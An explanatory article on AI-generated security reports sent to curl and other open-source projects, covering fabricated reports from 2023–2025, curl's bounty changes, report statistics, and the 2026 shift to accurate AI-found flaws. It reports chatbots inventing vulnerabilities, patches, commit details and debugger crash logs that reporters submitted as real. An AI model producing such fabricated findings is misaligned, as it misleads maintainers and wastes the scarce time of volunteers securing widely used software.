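# AI-generated bug reports and open-source maintainers: Daniel Stenberg, curl and the case against counting bounty reports as hacking skill

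## How curl's bug bounty worked and what the fabricated reports looked like

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. It exists as a command-line tool and as a library, libcurl, which other programs build in so that they can fetch a web page or upload a file. The Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg created it and still leads the project. In late 1996, according to curl's own history file, he was writing a chat bot and wanted it to convert currencies, so he extended a small download tool by the Brazilian developer Rafael Sagula. The tool took its present name in 1998 and libcurl followed in 2000, as Stenberg (2025) recounted in a set of slides.

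Many people use curl without knowing it. In blog posts around the release of *curl 8.23.0* in 2026, Stenberg mentioned that Apple has shipped it with every version of macOS since 2001 and that Microsoft bundles it with Windows. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he put the total at up to 30 billion installations in his talk at the FOSDEM conference. Stenberg (2026) counted one full-time employee in his slides for that talk.

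A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. Projects often encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities by running a bug bounty, which pays for each reported one that the project can confirm. curl ran a bounty from 2019 until January 2026 through HackerOne, a platform that collects reports and gives each reporter a reputation score. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg called the top sum a pipe dream and blamed it for the habit of labelling every report critical. In about five years, the team had rated only two of some eighty confirmed vulnerabilities above medium severity.

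In late 2023, people began asking chatbots about security flaws in curl and submitting the answers as bug reports, but the flaws did not exist. Stenberg calls such reports "AI slop". They matter beyond curl because the number of bounty submissions seems to measure how well AI can hack. curl is a good place to test this because its maintainers judge every report and then publish it, including the worthless ones.

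### From report to CVE

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl security team handled reports while the bounty was running. A reporter filed on HackerOne, where only that person and the security team could read the text. The team had seven members at the time (six by October 2026), all experienced curl maintainers, and on average one of them answered within an hour. Several members usually then took part in triage, which meant reading the claim, testing it and deciding what it was. This could take from hours to days, but the team dismissed most reports quickly. If someone had found a real fault with no security consequence, the team moved the discussion to the public bug tracker. If a claim might have merit, they asked questions and ran any code the reporter had supplied.

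For the small fraction of reports that survived, the team and the reporter worked out together what triggered the flaw and what it could lead to. They agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and wrote a patch. Fixes for low and medium flaws went into the public code as ordinary changes that didn't mention security. The team held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before the release, so attackers had little time to study them. They also wrote an advisory and assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability, which curl has the authority to issue itself. About a week before the release, they warned the maintainers of open-source operating systems. On release day they published everything, including the HackerOne conversation, and the reporter could claim the bounty.

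Deciding whether a flaw is a vulnerability takes judgment. curl's current disclosure policy lists many flaws that normally do not count, including small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can provoke, and anything in experimental features or test code. So a reporter can find and correctly describe a real flaw that does not count as a vulnerability.

*The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the bounty had drawn 415 reports and paid out over $70,000. The team had confirmed 64 of the reports (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed 77 (19%) as informative, which typically meant an ordinary bug. The other 274 (66%) were neither. The programme had been running since 2019, so much of that rubbish owed nothing to AI. Stenberg attributed it to "luck seekers" who searched the source code for suspicious patterns, or at best ran a basic scanner,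 and sent in the hits unexamined. It had not bothered him much, and he compared it to the stupidest kind of spam. Anyone who wants to blame AI for bad reports has to take that 66% as the baseline.

### The Bard report, October 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Stenberg announced that curl would soon publish a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2023-38545, and would keep the details secret until the fix came out. The day before publication, a HackerOne user, shelldoit (2023), filed *Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet* and marked it critical. The user had asked Bard, then Google's chatbot, about the vulnerability. Bard had supplied a cause, the corrected code, the number of the commit (the recorded change) and the name of the programmer who made it. The user claimed to have easily written an exploit from this and urged curl to remove the information from the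 internet.

The technical details were invented. Bard's version placed the flaw in curl_easy_setopt(), the function programs use to set options for a transfer, and attributed it to an integer overflow involving the timeout value. The real flaw, which Stenberg explained in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), was in the code for SOCKS5, a protocol for connecting through a proxy server. If a host name was too long to send to the proxy, curl decided to look it up itself and stored that decision in a local variable. But if the proxy was slow, the function returned and ran again later, and the variable went back to its original value. curl then copied the overlong name into a memory buffer that was too small for it. The "corrected" code in Bard's version also tests whether a number of type long is greater than the largest value a long can hold, which is never true.

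The fabrication was easy to spot because the reporter had named Bard and left a stock warning to use the code with caution in the pasted text. Stenberg recognised parts of older security issues mixed into something new, and closed the report.

Somebody did break the embargo on this vulnerability. On 12 October Satiro (2023), who had written the real patch, replied on the curl mailing list to an apology from the person responsible. This doesn't make the report credible, because neither of them mentioned Bard, and Bard's code repairs a different function from the one that was broken.

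### The WebSocket report, December 2023

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. At worst, an attacker can use it to run their own code. On 28 December 2023, a user named hackers_ (2024) filed *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, which curl made public a few days later. The reporter linked to a line in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. On that line, curl calls strcpy, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The reporter wrote that an attacker need only provide an overlong nonce (a random value that goes into the opening request), and included a tidy fix.

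The line exists and does call strcpy, a function that C programmers worry about. The phrase "without proper bounds checking" is false, but a reader can only see that by reading the lines above. In the copy of curl's source kept by Google's Fuchsia operating-system project, curl generates the nonce itself from 16 random bytes, so an attacker cannot supply an overlong one. curl then encodes the nonce, compares its length with the size of the buffer, and stops with an error if it does not fit. It calls strcpy only after the nonce passes this check.

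Stenberg had little reason to suspect the report at first. He had never seen the user before, but the account had a decent HackerOne reputation and had filed security reports previously. The report was detailed and in good English, and he thought it looked better than the average first post. He also stayed relaxed because WebSocket support was still experimental and so outside the bounty. He read the code three times and found nothing. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, he asked where exactly the overflow would happen. The answers contained more invented details. A reader of his blog pointed out that one answer began with "Certainly!" and offered to elaborate on the concerns of "the triager", meaning Stenberg himself. He closed the report that afternoon.

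Stenberg saw several signs that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, had written the replies, but he did not know for sure. It is clearer that the user had a respectable record on HackerOne and still reported a vulnerability that did not exist. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence against inferring skill from a ranking.

### The HTTP/3 report, May 2025

By the spring of 2025, the fabricated reports had become more convincing. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described an attack on curl 8.13.0 through HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol that carries several streams of data over one connection. The reporter claimed that a malicious server could declare streams 3 and 7 dependent on each other, and that this loop would corrupt curl's memory and might let the server run code on the victim's machine.

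The submission had the form of a professional penetration test, with numbered sections. It contained:

- a patch to turn aioquic, a Python implementation of the protocol, into the malicious server
- code for that server and a script to launch the attack
- a session in GDB, a debugger, with the crash that one should expect to see
- a rule for detecting the attack on a network

The crash supposedly happened in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, with one of the processor's registers holding 0x4141414141414141. That value makes the report look more convincing. The letter A has the code 41 in hexadecimal, and attackers often flood memory with As, so a register full of them is a classic sign that the attacker's data has ended up somewhere it should not be.

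The curl team found that the patch did not apply to the latest versions of the Python tool, as Purdy (2025) recounted in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting "AI slop" vulnerabilities*. When the team raised this, the reporter answered questions nobody had asked ("What is a Cyclic Dependency?"), gave basic instructions for applying patches, and never sent one that worked. The function where the crash supposedly happened did not exist, so the debugger session was fabricated too. Stenberg used the report as his example at FOSDEM, where his slide ended with "Nothing in this report is real". Brockmeier quoted him as saying he had been a bit inexperienced and had "wasted far too much time" on it.

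I think a crash log would normally settle much of triage, because it is evidence that the reporter ran the program and saw it crash.

 Here the log was as cheap to produce as the prose around it.

### What a false report costs

In January 2024, Stenberg complained that worthless reports waste more time when they are better written. A maintainer can reject a crude report at a glance, but has to refute a polished one. If the report claims that a check is missing, someone has to read the code until they are sure the check is there. Stenberg spent hardly any time on the Bard report, while the exchange over the WebSocket report lasted most of a day. Maintainers can't skip this work, because security problems take priority over everything else in the project, and wrongly dismissing one would leave a hole in software that runs almost everywhere.

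Writing style is only weak evidence that a report is fabricated. Stenberg told Purdy that the AI reports were suspiciously friendly, in perfect English and full of neat bullet points. He said one reporter had pasted in the prompt, which ended "and make it sound alarming". But he had written in 2024 that people with weak English can legitimately use AI to phrase or translate a genuine finding. Rejecting every report that sounds like a chatbot would reject those findings too.

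In his July 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg gave enough figures for a rough estimate of the time reports took. Each one occupied three or four members of the team for perhaps 30 minutes, and sometimes up to three hours, per person. Eight had come in during the previous week, so the low estimate for that week is 3 × 0.5 × 8 = 12 person-hours and the high estimate is 4 × 3 × 8 = 96. The high estimate assumes that every report took each person three hours; four people at one hour each gives 32. These are guesses, not logged hours, and the week was unusual. At that year's average of about two submissions a week, the range is 3 to 24 person-hours.

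Even the low figures are a burden for maintainers with little time for curl. Stenberg works on curl full time and could lose three hours and still get other things done. His colleagues, he wrote, might have only three hours a week for it, so one drawn-out report could use up all of that time. The sender risks very little. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but a newcomer can open another account the following week.

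### What Stenberg claimed in January 2024

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg wrote that he had yet to see good examples of AI finding and reporting security problems productively, but he was sure that it could be done. He was convinced that tools would appear that worked better, "at least part of the time", and suspected that adding even a tiny intelligent human check would improve the results a great deal. He also predicted more rubbish reports. By May 2025 he was angrier but still qualified his criticism, telling Purdy that LLMs "cannot find security problems, at least not like they are being used here".

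The way these people used AI supports his view. The Bard user asked a chatbot about a secret instead of having it search curl's code, and it made one up. The WebSocket reporter, if a model was involved, passed on a comment about one line that the neighbouring lines show to be wrong. The HTTP/3 reporter presented a crash that never happened. Nobody in these cases gave a model the whole source, a compiler and a way to find out it was wrong, so the failures reveal little about what a well-used model could do, even at the time. They are good evidence that a report can have a correct line number, a reporter with a decent reputation or a complete crash log and still describe a vulnerability that does not exist.

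By July 2025 Stenberg had a public list of 21 fabricated reports, six of them with "buffer overflow" in the title. He had collected them as illustrations, so the list doesn't show how common such reports were. It would also have left out any valid report from someone who used AI without saying so. Measuring how common the fabrications were requires counting every report curl received, valid or not, year by year.

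## Curl's report counts and rule changes, 2024 to 2026

In his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg dated the programme's decline to the second half of 2024. His earlier counts fit that date. The programme had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 vulnerabilities by January 2024, and the totals were 477 and 73 when he published new statistics that autumn. In those roughly nine months, the team confirmed 9 of 62 new reports, or 15%, the same rate as before. Fabricated reports like the two from 2023 were still too rare to change the totals noticeably.

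### The AI question and instant bans, May 2025

In May 2025, the month of the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg announced that anyone reporting a flaw through HackerOne would now have to say whether they had used AI to find it or write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether a thinking person was involved. The team would also instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop. Stenberg added that the project had "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help".

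That statement covers only the reports that the team knew involved AI, either because the reporter admitted it or because the text made it obvious, which is more likely in a bad report. If someone had found a real flaw with a model's help, checked it and described it in their own words, the team would have credited the find to a human. The statement is still some evidence, because anyone who had found a real flaw with AI had good reason to boast about it.

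Neither the question about AI use nor the bans worked. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that people answered the question honestly in three or four reports, then stopped admitting to AI. This is unsurprising, since the team interrogated anyone who said yes and could not check whether a no was true. Bans failed for the same reason as HackerOne's reputation penalties, which was that users could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat.

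Stenberg had already observed in *Death by a thousand slops* that many of the reporters seemed to believe they were helping. Penalties don't deter people who think they have found a critical flaw.

### Most bad reports in 2025 were not identifiable as AI slop

By early July 2025, about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and the team had identified about 20% as AI slop. The other 75% or so were not vulnerabilities, but the team could not identify them as slop.

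Some of the 75 were presumably ordinary bugs. If these still made up 19% of submissions, as in earlier years, then another 56% were worthless but not recognisably AI-made. Stenberg wrote that "human slop" was increasing too, though he often suspected AI there as well. AI-made rubbish could therefore be anywhere from 20% to about three quarters of all submissions, and the counts can't narrow that range. About two thirds of reports were already worthless before chatbots played any part.

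The numbers are also small. At two submissions a week, 5% of half a year's reports is about three vulnerabilities, so one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by two percentage points. But volume was rising, and in September 2025 Stenberg said curl was receiving three or four reports a week.

### The end of the rewards, January 2026

On 14 January 2026 Stenberg proposed dropping the bug bounty, and it ended on 31 January. In almost seven years it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. He was proud of that, but the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025.

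Stenberg gave three reasons for ending curl's bug bounty. One was AI slop. Another was that reports without obvious signs of AI had also got worse, presumably because AI had misled their senders too. He also felt that many reporters were acting in bad faith. They would argue at length that a finding was critical, but would not write a fix or help improve curl.

Curl's count of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 64 in January 2024 to 87 in January 2026. That is 23 in about 25 months, or just under one a month, compared with just over one a month before 2024. These totals don't support the idea that the good researchers had left, even though the confirmed rate was below 5%. Bounty activity grew for two years, and submissions more than doubled, but the rate of real discoveries hardly changed. This is strong evidence against treating bounty activity as a measure of hacking skill.

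Stenberg also suggested that the rate may have fallen because people had found the easy bugs in the first five years. By autumn 2024 the bounty had rewarded only 27 people for 69 findings, including 25 by Harry Sintonen. Stenberg expected the best reporters to keep reporting without pay.

People kept suggesting an entry fee instead, perhaps refundable for a proper report. Stenberg agreed in 2025 that a fee would probably reduce the flood of reports, but he found it hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone. In January he added that charging people in many countries is complicated, that disputed payments would create more work, and that a fee would put off some people who had found real problems. He did not rule out introducing one later.

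When curl stopped paying bounties, it also left HackerOne and asked people to report through GitHub, which hosts its source code. It kept its threat to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent slop. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the problem, and HackerOne's figures showed that curl got more noise than comparable projects, but he warned that he could be wrong.

### One month on GitHub

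On 4 February 2026, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. In *Daniel's week*, his email to subscribers, Stenberg (12 February 2026) wrote that the number of reports had fallen but he could not yet tell why. Slop had already turned up in the new inbox.

By the end of February 2026, curl had received 8 reports through GitHub, one of them a real vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* for 27 February. This was about two a week, down from three or four a week the previous autumn. But curl had stopped paying and changed platforms on the same day, so either change could explain the drop.

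The team disliked GitHub's reporting system, and Stenberg listed fifteen complaints in *curl security moves again* (2026). GitHub emailed the full text of each report, which risked leaking secret flaws. Team members could not discuss a report privately among themselves, and curl could not enter its own CVE numbers. They also had no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop, which would have ended the public record that makes curl's experience useful as evidence.

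On 1 March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. New reports arrived immediately, and Stenberg felt as if people had been waiting for the inbox to reopen.

### The return of accurate reports, March to May 2026

In *High-Quality Chaos*, published on 22 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15 to 16%, and volume was about double that of 2025. Nearly every report now involved AI. He could tell from the wording and from duplicates, in which different people reported the same finding with a level of detail that he thought humans writing on their own would not produce.

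The share of reports that described a real but harmless fault had also risen. In November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) put it at about 43% for the earlier part of the year. Including the 15% confirmed as vulnerabilities, about 58% of reports identified something wrong in curl, compared with 35% up to autumn 2024. Reports were much more accurate than they had ever been under the bounty, but most still did not describe a vulnerability.

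It was sometimes hard to decide whether a report described a vulnerability or just a bug. *Daniel's week* for 18 April 2026 records that one Friday that month the team confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then reclassified it as a bug. With only six or seven confirmed vulnerabilities in a release, one such decision visibly changes the rate.

By 26 May, when Stenberg published *The pressure*, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through the release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record. Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, but he was working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

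Every vulnerability that curl had published since October 2023 was of low or medium severity. Stenberg took this as good news about curl. It also limits what can be inferred about the reporters from the rising count, since they were finding many more real flaws but not yet serious ones.

### Why the confirmed rate needs the volume beside it

The return to 15% did not mean a return to normal. The weekly figures below are calculated from the counts above. For April 2026, they use Stenberg's average of one report every 20 hours, or 8.4 a week (168 ÷ 20).

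| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed rate | Vulnerabilities per week | Other reports per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to autumn 2024 | about 1.5 | 15% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| April 2026 | about 8.4 | 15% | 1.3 | 7.1 |

The first and last rows have the same confirmed rate, but in April 2026 the team had between five and six times as many reports of each kind, both real vulnerabilities to fix and other reports to read and turn down. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities had more than tripled since the first half of 2025 and roughly doubled since September 2025, when three or four reports a week were arriving.

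The estimate of 1.3 vulnerabilities a week roughly matches what curl published. Version 8.20.0 came out on 29 April, seven weeks after the previous release, with eight CVEs. That was the most in one release since a security audit in 2016, according to *Daniel's week* for 8 May 2026.

The workload grew faster than the table suggests, because an accurate report takes longer to handle than a silly one. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a Stockholm conference in October, Stenberg (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue. A confirmed flaw also needs a patch, an advisory and a search for the version that introduced it. So 2026 was harder for the maintainers than 2025, even though the reports were much better.

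### The pause in July

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. Only paying support customers would get security help. The maintainers went back to reviewing code and writing features, and in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) he called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. He expected a backlog of reports in August, many of them duplicates.

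Curl received seven reports in the week it reopened the form, one of them confirmed, according to *Daniel's week* for 8 August 2026. The first arrived 30 minutes after the form reopened on 3 August. At the May rate, a month's closure should have held back thirty or more. Reporters may have turned to other projects, since Stenberg sat on other security teams where reports had hardly slowed. Or perhaps few people hold on to a finding that took them little effort to produce. Either way, the number of reports curl receives depends partly on whether it is inviting them, not only on how many flaws people can find.

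The lull lasted a few weeks. On 14 August, Stenberg noted one old-fashioned slop report from someone who seemed "grossly misled by his AI". The team banned the sender.

### Low and medium flaws go public, October 2026

Curl was again receiving a large number of reports by autumn. Stenberg's October slides included September charts of the time between reports, the slop rate, the share of plain bugs and the confirmed rate. Beside them, he wrote that the flow of reports was not slowing, the quality looked fine and the slop rate stayed low. He summed up the reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security".

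*Daniel's week* for 9 October 2026 listed 24 vulnerabilities pending for curl 8.23.0, another record. One was the first high-severity flaw in three years, so the team had brought the release forward to 14 October. The April release had eight CVEs, and in mid-June Stenberg had counted eighteen pending for another release. If the team withdrew none of the pending ones, those three releases alone would reach the 50 that he had forecast in April for the whole year.

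Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 that about ten reports a day had come in over a weekend and the days after it, and that he had spent most of a week sorting them. The team decided to change the process again. From 26 October, people were to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. Only reports of high and critical flaws would stay private on HackerOne.

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that handling minor vulnerabilities in public would let outsiders help judge reports, check fixes and write advisories. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be below high severity, so the change moved nearly all the work into public view. He was not worried that someone would post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because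 reporters almost never understate their findings.

Curl could not ignore low-severity flaws, because a reporter who is refused a CVE can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that oversees CVE numbering. Someone did so in February 2026 over a bug in how curl matched host names to security certificates. The bug put users at risk only if they connected to a name beginning with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system does not allow. Curl had fixed the bug but considered it "lower than LOW". MITRE asked for curl's reasoning three times and agreed with curl in June, as Stenberg recounted in *a CVE dispute* (2026).

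Four days before the new process began, Stenberg explained in *ignore the slop* (2026) why he would not follow that advice. He wrote that slop had been practically gone since spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some AI, and they were typically accurate but far too long. Many included working code to trigger the fault, which had once been the hard part of a reporter's job and now took "a prompt or two". He noted that AI was still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as were human reporters.

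This also makes the disclosure question from May 2025 pointless, because if every report involves AI, the team can't judge a report's quality from a yes.

### What changed at the same time

When someone asked why the reports had improved in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He is probably right about the tools. Near-identical reports from different people suggest that they were running similar software, and maintainers elsewhere told him they were seeing the same rise. But curl had made a change of its own when it stopped paying for reports only a month earlier.

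Ending the rewards cannot explain why the number of reports doubled. It might explain part of why the slop disappeared, because people with nothing real to report had less reason to try. Comparing February's reports with earlier ones could have tested this, but the move to GitHub made the comparison unreliable. Restoring the rewards for a few months would be a better test, but nobody at curl wants to run it.

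The counts do not separate better models from better users either. Reporters rarely named their tools, and curl would record one confirmed vulnerability whether an accurate report came from a careful person with an average model or a careless person with an excellent one. Duplicates make this worse, since ten people running the same tool can send ten reports of one flaw.

Curl has also narrowed what it counts as a vulnerability. AI models often find odd combinations of libcurl's options that misbehave but that no real program is likely to use, and in October Stenberg said he would reject more of these. By November the project was gradually raising its requirements for a low-severity rating. The stricter standard can't explain the recovery in spring, because it lowers the confirmed rate. But some flaws that counted in April might not count now, and later rates will look worse even if the reports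 are just as good. In one week in November, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none, according to *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026.

Counting has become harder as well. The team now labels each public report while assessing it, and *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) invites anyone to dispute the verdict. More than 50 reports had arrived under the new process by 14 November, but in the same weeks the team was importing 45 findings from an AI scan of curl that it had requested. Some people have begun to file AI-found faults as ordinary bugs, without any security claim, so these aren't counted as vulnerability reports. On 5 December Stenberg could say only that curl was still getting "quite a large amount" of reports. Nineteen CVEs were then waiting for the 9 December release.

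## What other maintainers and studies of many projects report

Curl is one project, and Stenberg writes about it more than most maintainers write about theirs. Other projects also received fabricated reports, and some saw the same shift towards accurate ones in 2026. But the number of reports and the timing varied a lot, and not every project that closed its bounty blamed AI slop.

### Python, 2024 to 2026

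Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, helps triage reports for several projects, including CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language. In December 2024, he warned of a worrying trend of "slop security reports" in *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024). He was unsure of the cause, but suggested LLMs, spurious results from scanning tools, or reporters who did not think critically.

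Larson's best-known example, which Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* quotes, involved urllib3, a Python library for making web requests. A tool had flagged urllib3 for using SSLv2, an obsolete and insecure encryption protocol, but the code mentions SSLv2 only to disable it. The tool may not have used AI. Just before giving this example, in a sentence Socket quotes, Larson was complaining about people who run security scanners and report whatever comes out. The people Stenberg calls "luck seekers" had been doing the same to curl for years.

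Larson advised maintainers to treat low-quality reports as if they were malicious. They should match the reporter's effort, meaning "near zero", according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*. In practice, this meant closing the report with a short note asking for more justification. This protects maintainers' time only if they can easily recognise a bad report, which they could not easily do with the polished ones sent to curl.

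He also pointed out that maintainers are discouraged from discussing security reports in public, so a project that has never complained about slop may still have received a lot of it.

The CPython developer hugovk (2026), in *Security*, counted the private advisories that people opened on GitHub to report possible vulnerabilities. There were 18 in the second half of 2024, 41 in 2025 and 175 in roughly the first half of 2026, a rise from about 3 a month to about 29.

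Some of this rise is because Python had only recently begun steering people from email to GitHub. But email discussions increased too, from about 15 a month between 2023 and 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. They had also reached about 40 a month in 2021 and 2022, when chatbots can hardly have been the reason.

Confirmed vulnerabilities rose more slowly. Python had just over 20 CVEs in 2025 and was projected to have around 65 in 2026, roughly a threefold rise, while advisories rose more than eightfold. A smaller share of reports probably led to a CVE, although the switch from email exaggerates the gap and CVEs appear some time after the reports. As at curl, many of the other reports described ordinary bugs, and many described no real problem.

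Python's *Security policy* now requires reporters to check a bug against the project's threat models, which define what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. A bug does not count, for example, if attackers need control over how Python is launched, or if it affects only code unlikely to run in production. Reporters may use an LLM to search for bugs, which Larson had told them not to do in 2024, but they must verify the results before submitting them, including whether the functions named in the report exist. The project can ban repeat offenders even when their findings are technically sound. The policy promises reporters credit but doesn't mention payment, so cash rewards can't be the whole reason for the flood of reports.

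The Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026) summarises a discussion Larson hosted there for open-source maintainers. Many of the reports they received were duplicates, verbose or extremely poor, but valid and nearly valid reports had also increased. By one estimate, handling vulnerabilities had gone from about 20% of the time spent on a project to "almost all" of it. The maintainers could not tell whether written threat models were improving the reports. Only a handful of maintainers attended, and those with many security reports to handle had more reason to come.

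### Log4j and the paused bounties

Log4j, a Java library that programs use to write logs, became famous in December 2021 for Log4Shell, a vulnerability that affected a wide range of software. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, Log4j maintainer Piotr Karwasz, posting as ppkarwasz (2026), gave figures for the bounty that covers Log4j and two sister projects. It received 32 reports between July 2024 and November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. It then received 17 reports in December, 20 in January and 13 in the part of February before he wrote. December and January each brought about ten times as many reports as the average month before them.

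Karwasz called this effectively a denial of service. Recent submissions were overwhelmingly AI-generated, and perhaps one in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue. He decided to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on these reports. The team would quickly sort them into serious and questionable, and the questionable ones might wait for months.

The bounty continued. Karwasz's *Lessons from Log4Shell* later gave a total of 140 reports and 10 CVEs and listed the bounty among the project's improvements. Subtracting the earlier 32 reports and 3 CVEs leaves 108 reports and 7 CVEs, or about 6%, compared with 9% before the surge. The volume of reports had changed far more than their quality, and with so few CVEs the two rates are hard to tell apart.

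Other programmes did stop, for different reasons:

- In January 2026 Schwartz (2026), in *Keycloak's Bug Bounty Program on YesWeHack*, announced a pause at Keycloak, a system for managing logins, because it had received "a lot of good submissions" and needed time to sort them.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that had paid over $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, paused by April. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne's explanation was that AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.
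- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, as heise online's *Due to AI* reports.

A closed bounty is therefore poor evidence that AI reports are bad. Good reports can overwhelm a team too.

Google's pause came much later and looks more like the old problem of invalid reports. Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026, according to the programme's rules, cited in *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had already complained in March about hallucinated bugs and low-impact issues. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the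 invalid submissions had overwhelmed reviewers.

By then, curl no longer paid rewards and was getting very little slop, while Google had still been offering rewards. This fits Stenberg's suspicion about money, but two programmes are too few to settle it, and Google may also call real bugs "invalid" when they pose little risk.

### Linux and Go

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, had less trouble with slop than Stenberg. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), he said the kernel security team received about one hallucinated report a week, which he thought was not bad compared with other projects.

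In late March 2026, he described the change to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) for *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said in the passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He said the reports were now good and real, and he believed all open-source projects were seeing this, but he could not explain it. His date, around the end of February, is close to when curl's reports improved. Linux had not just cancelled a bounty like curl's, so his account supports Stenberg's view that the tools had changed. It does not show that every project switched at once, and Google's complaints in October suggest that some did not.

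Accurate reports were often duplicates. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that the flood of AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as GamingOnLinux (2026) reported. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report such a bug on the same day.

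Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, drew a more radical conclusion in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026). He used to tell colleagues that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but never a security report, because the reporter offered a rare insight and kept it confidential until a fix was ready. In return, the project owed the reporter a prompt answer and public credit.

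Valsorda thinks both halves of that bargain have lost their value. He wrote that LLMs are now as good as almost any security researcher and that maintainers can run them too. Attackers can run them as well, so keeping a report secret protects users less. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. He reckoned a security inbox and the raw output of an LLM contain about the same proportion of useful findings.

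Days earlier, Valsorda had argued that curl's month without reports went too far. Now he found he could no longer argue that handling the inbox was the best use of a maintainer's time.

Some replies pushed back. Avery Pennarun expected flaws to become hard to find again once projects had fixed those that current models can find. Frederik Braun thought exceptional reports still deserved special treatment, and Valsorda agreed. William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, largely supported Valsorda. Many of the reports Woodruff triages described a real defect whose effect on a typical user was unclear, which is the same "just a bug" problem that curl has, although he has no connection to curl's rules.

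### Whether curl was hit harder than others

When Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026, he cited HackerOne's comparison of curl with other open-source programmes on its platform. Submissions to Ruby, Node and Rails, all very widely used, had stayed flat while curl's rose sharply. Ruby is a programming language, Rails is a framework for building websites in it, and Node runs JavaScript outside the browser.

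This is the best evidence that curl was unusual, because one platform counted all four programmes. It covers total submissions, so it doesn't show how many involved AI, and it ends before the surge of accurate reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, described a broader problem. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, while some projects now received hundreds at a time. Axios added that slop was mainly reaching the most popular projects. If so, a project may have to be popular to attract slop, but Ruby, Node and Rails show that popularity isn't enough.

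The size of curl's increase should therefore not be generalized to other projects. There is better evidence that the later change in quality extended beyond curl, because Linux maintainers described the same change within weeks.

### A study of 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues studied public bug reports instead of private security reports. They listed the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages, kept the 376 with moderate activity, and picked 100 of those at random. With the Linux kernel added, the sample contained 120,918 bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026.

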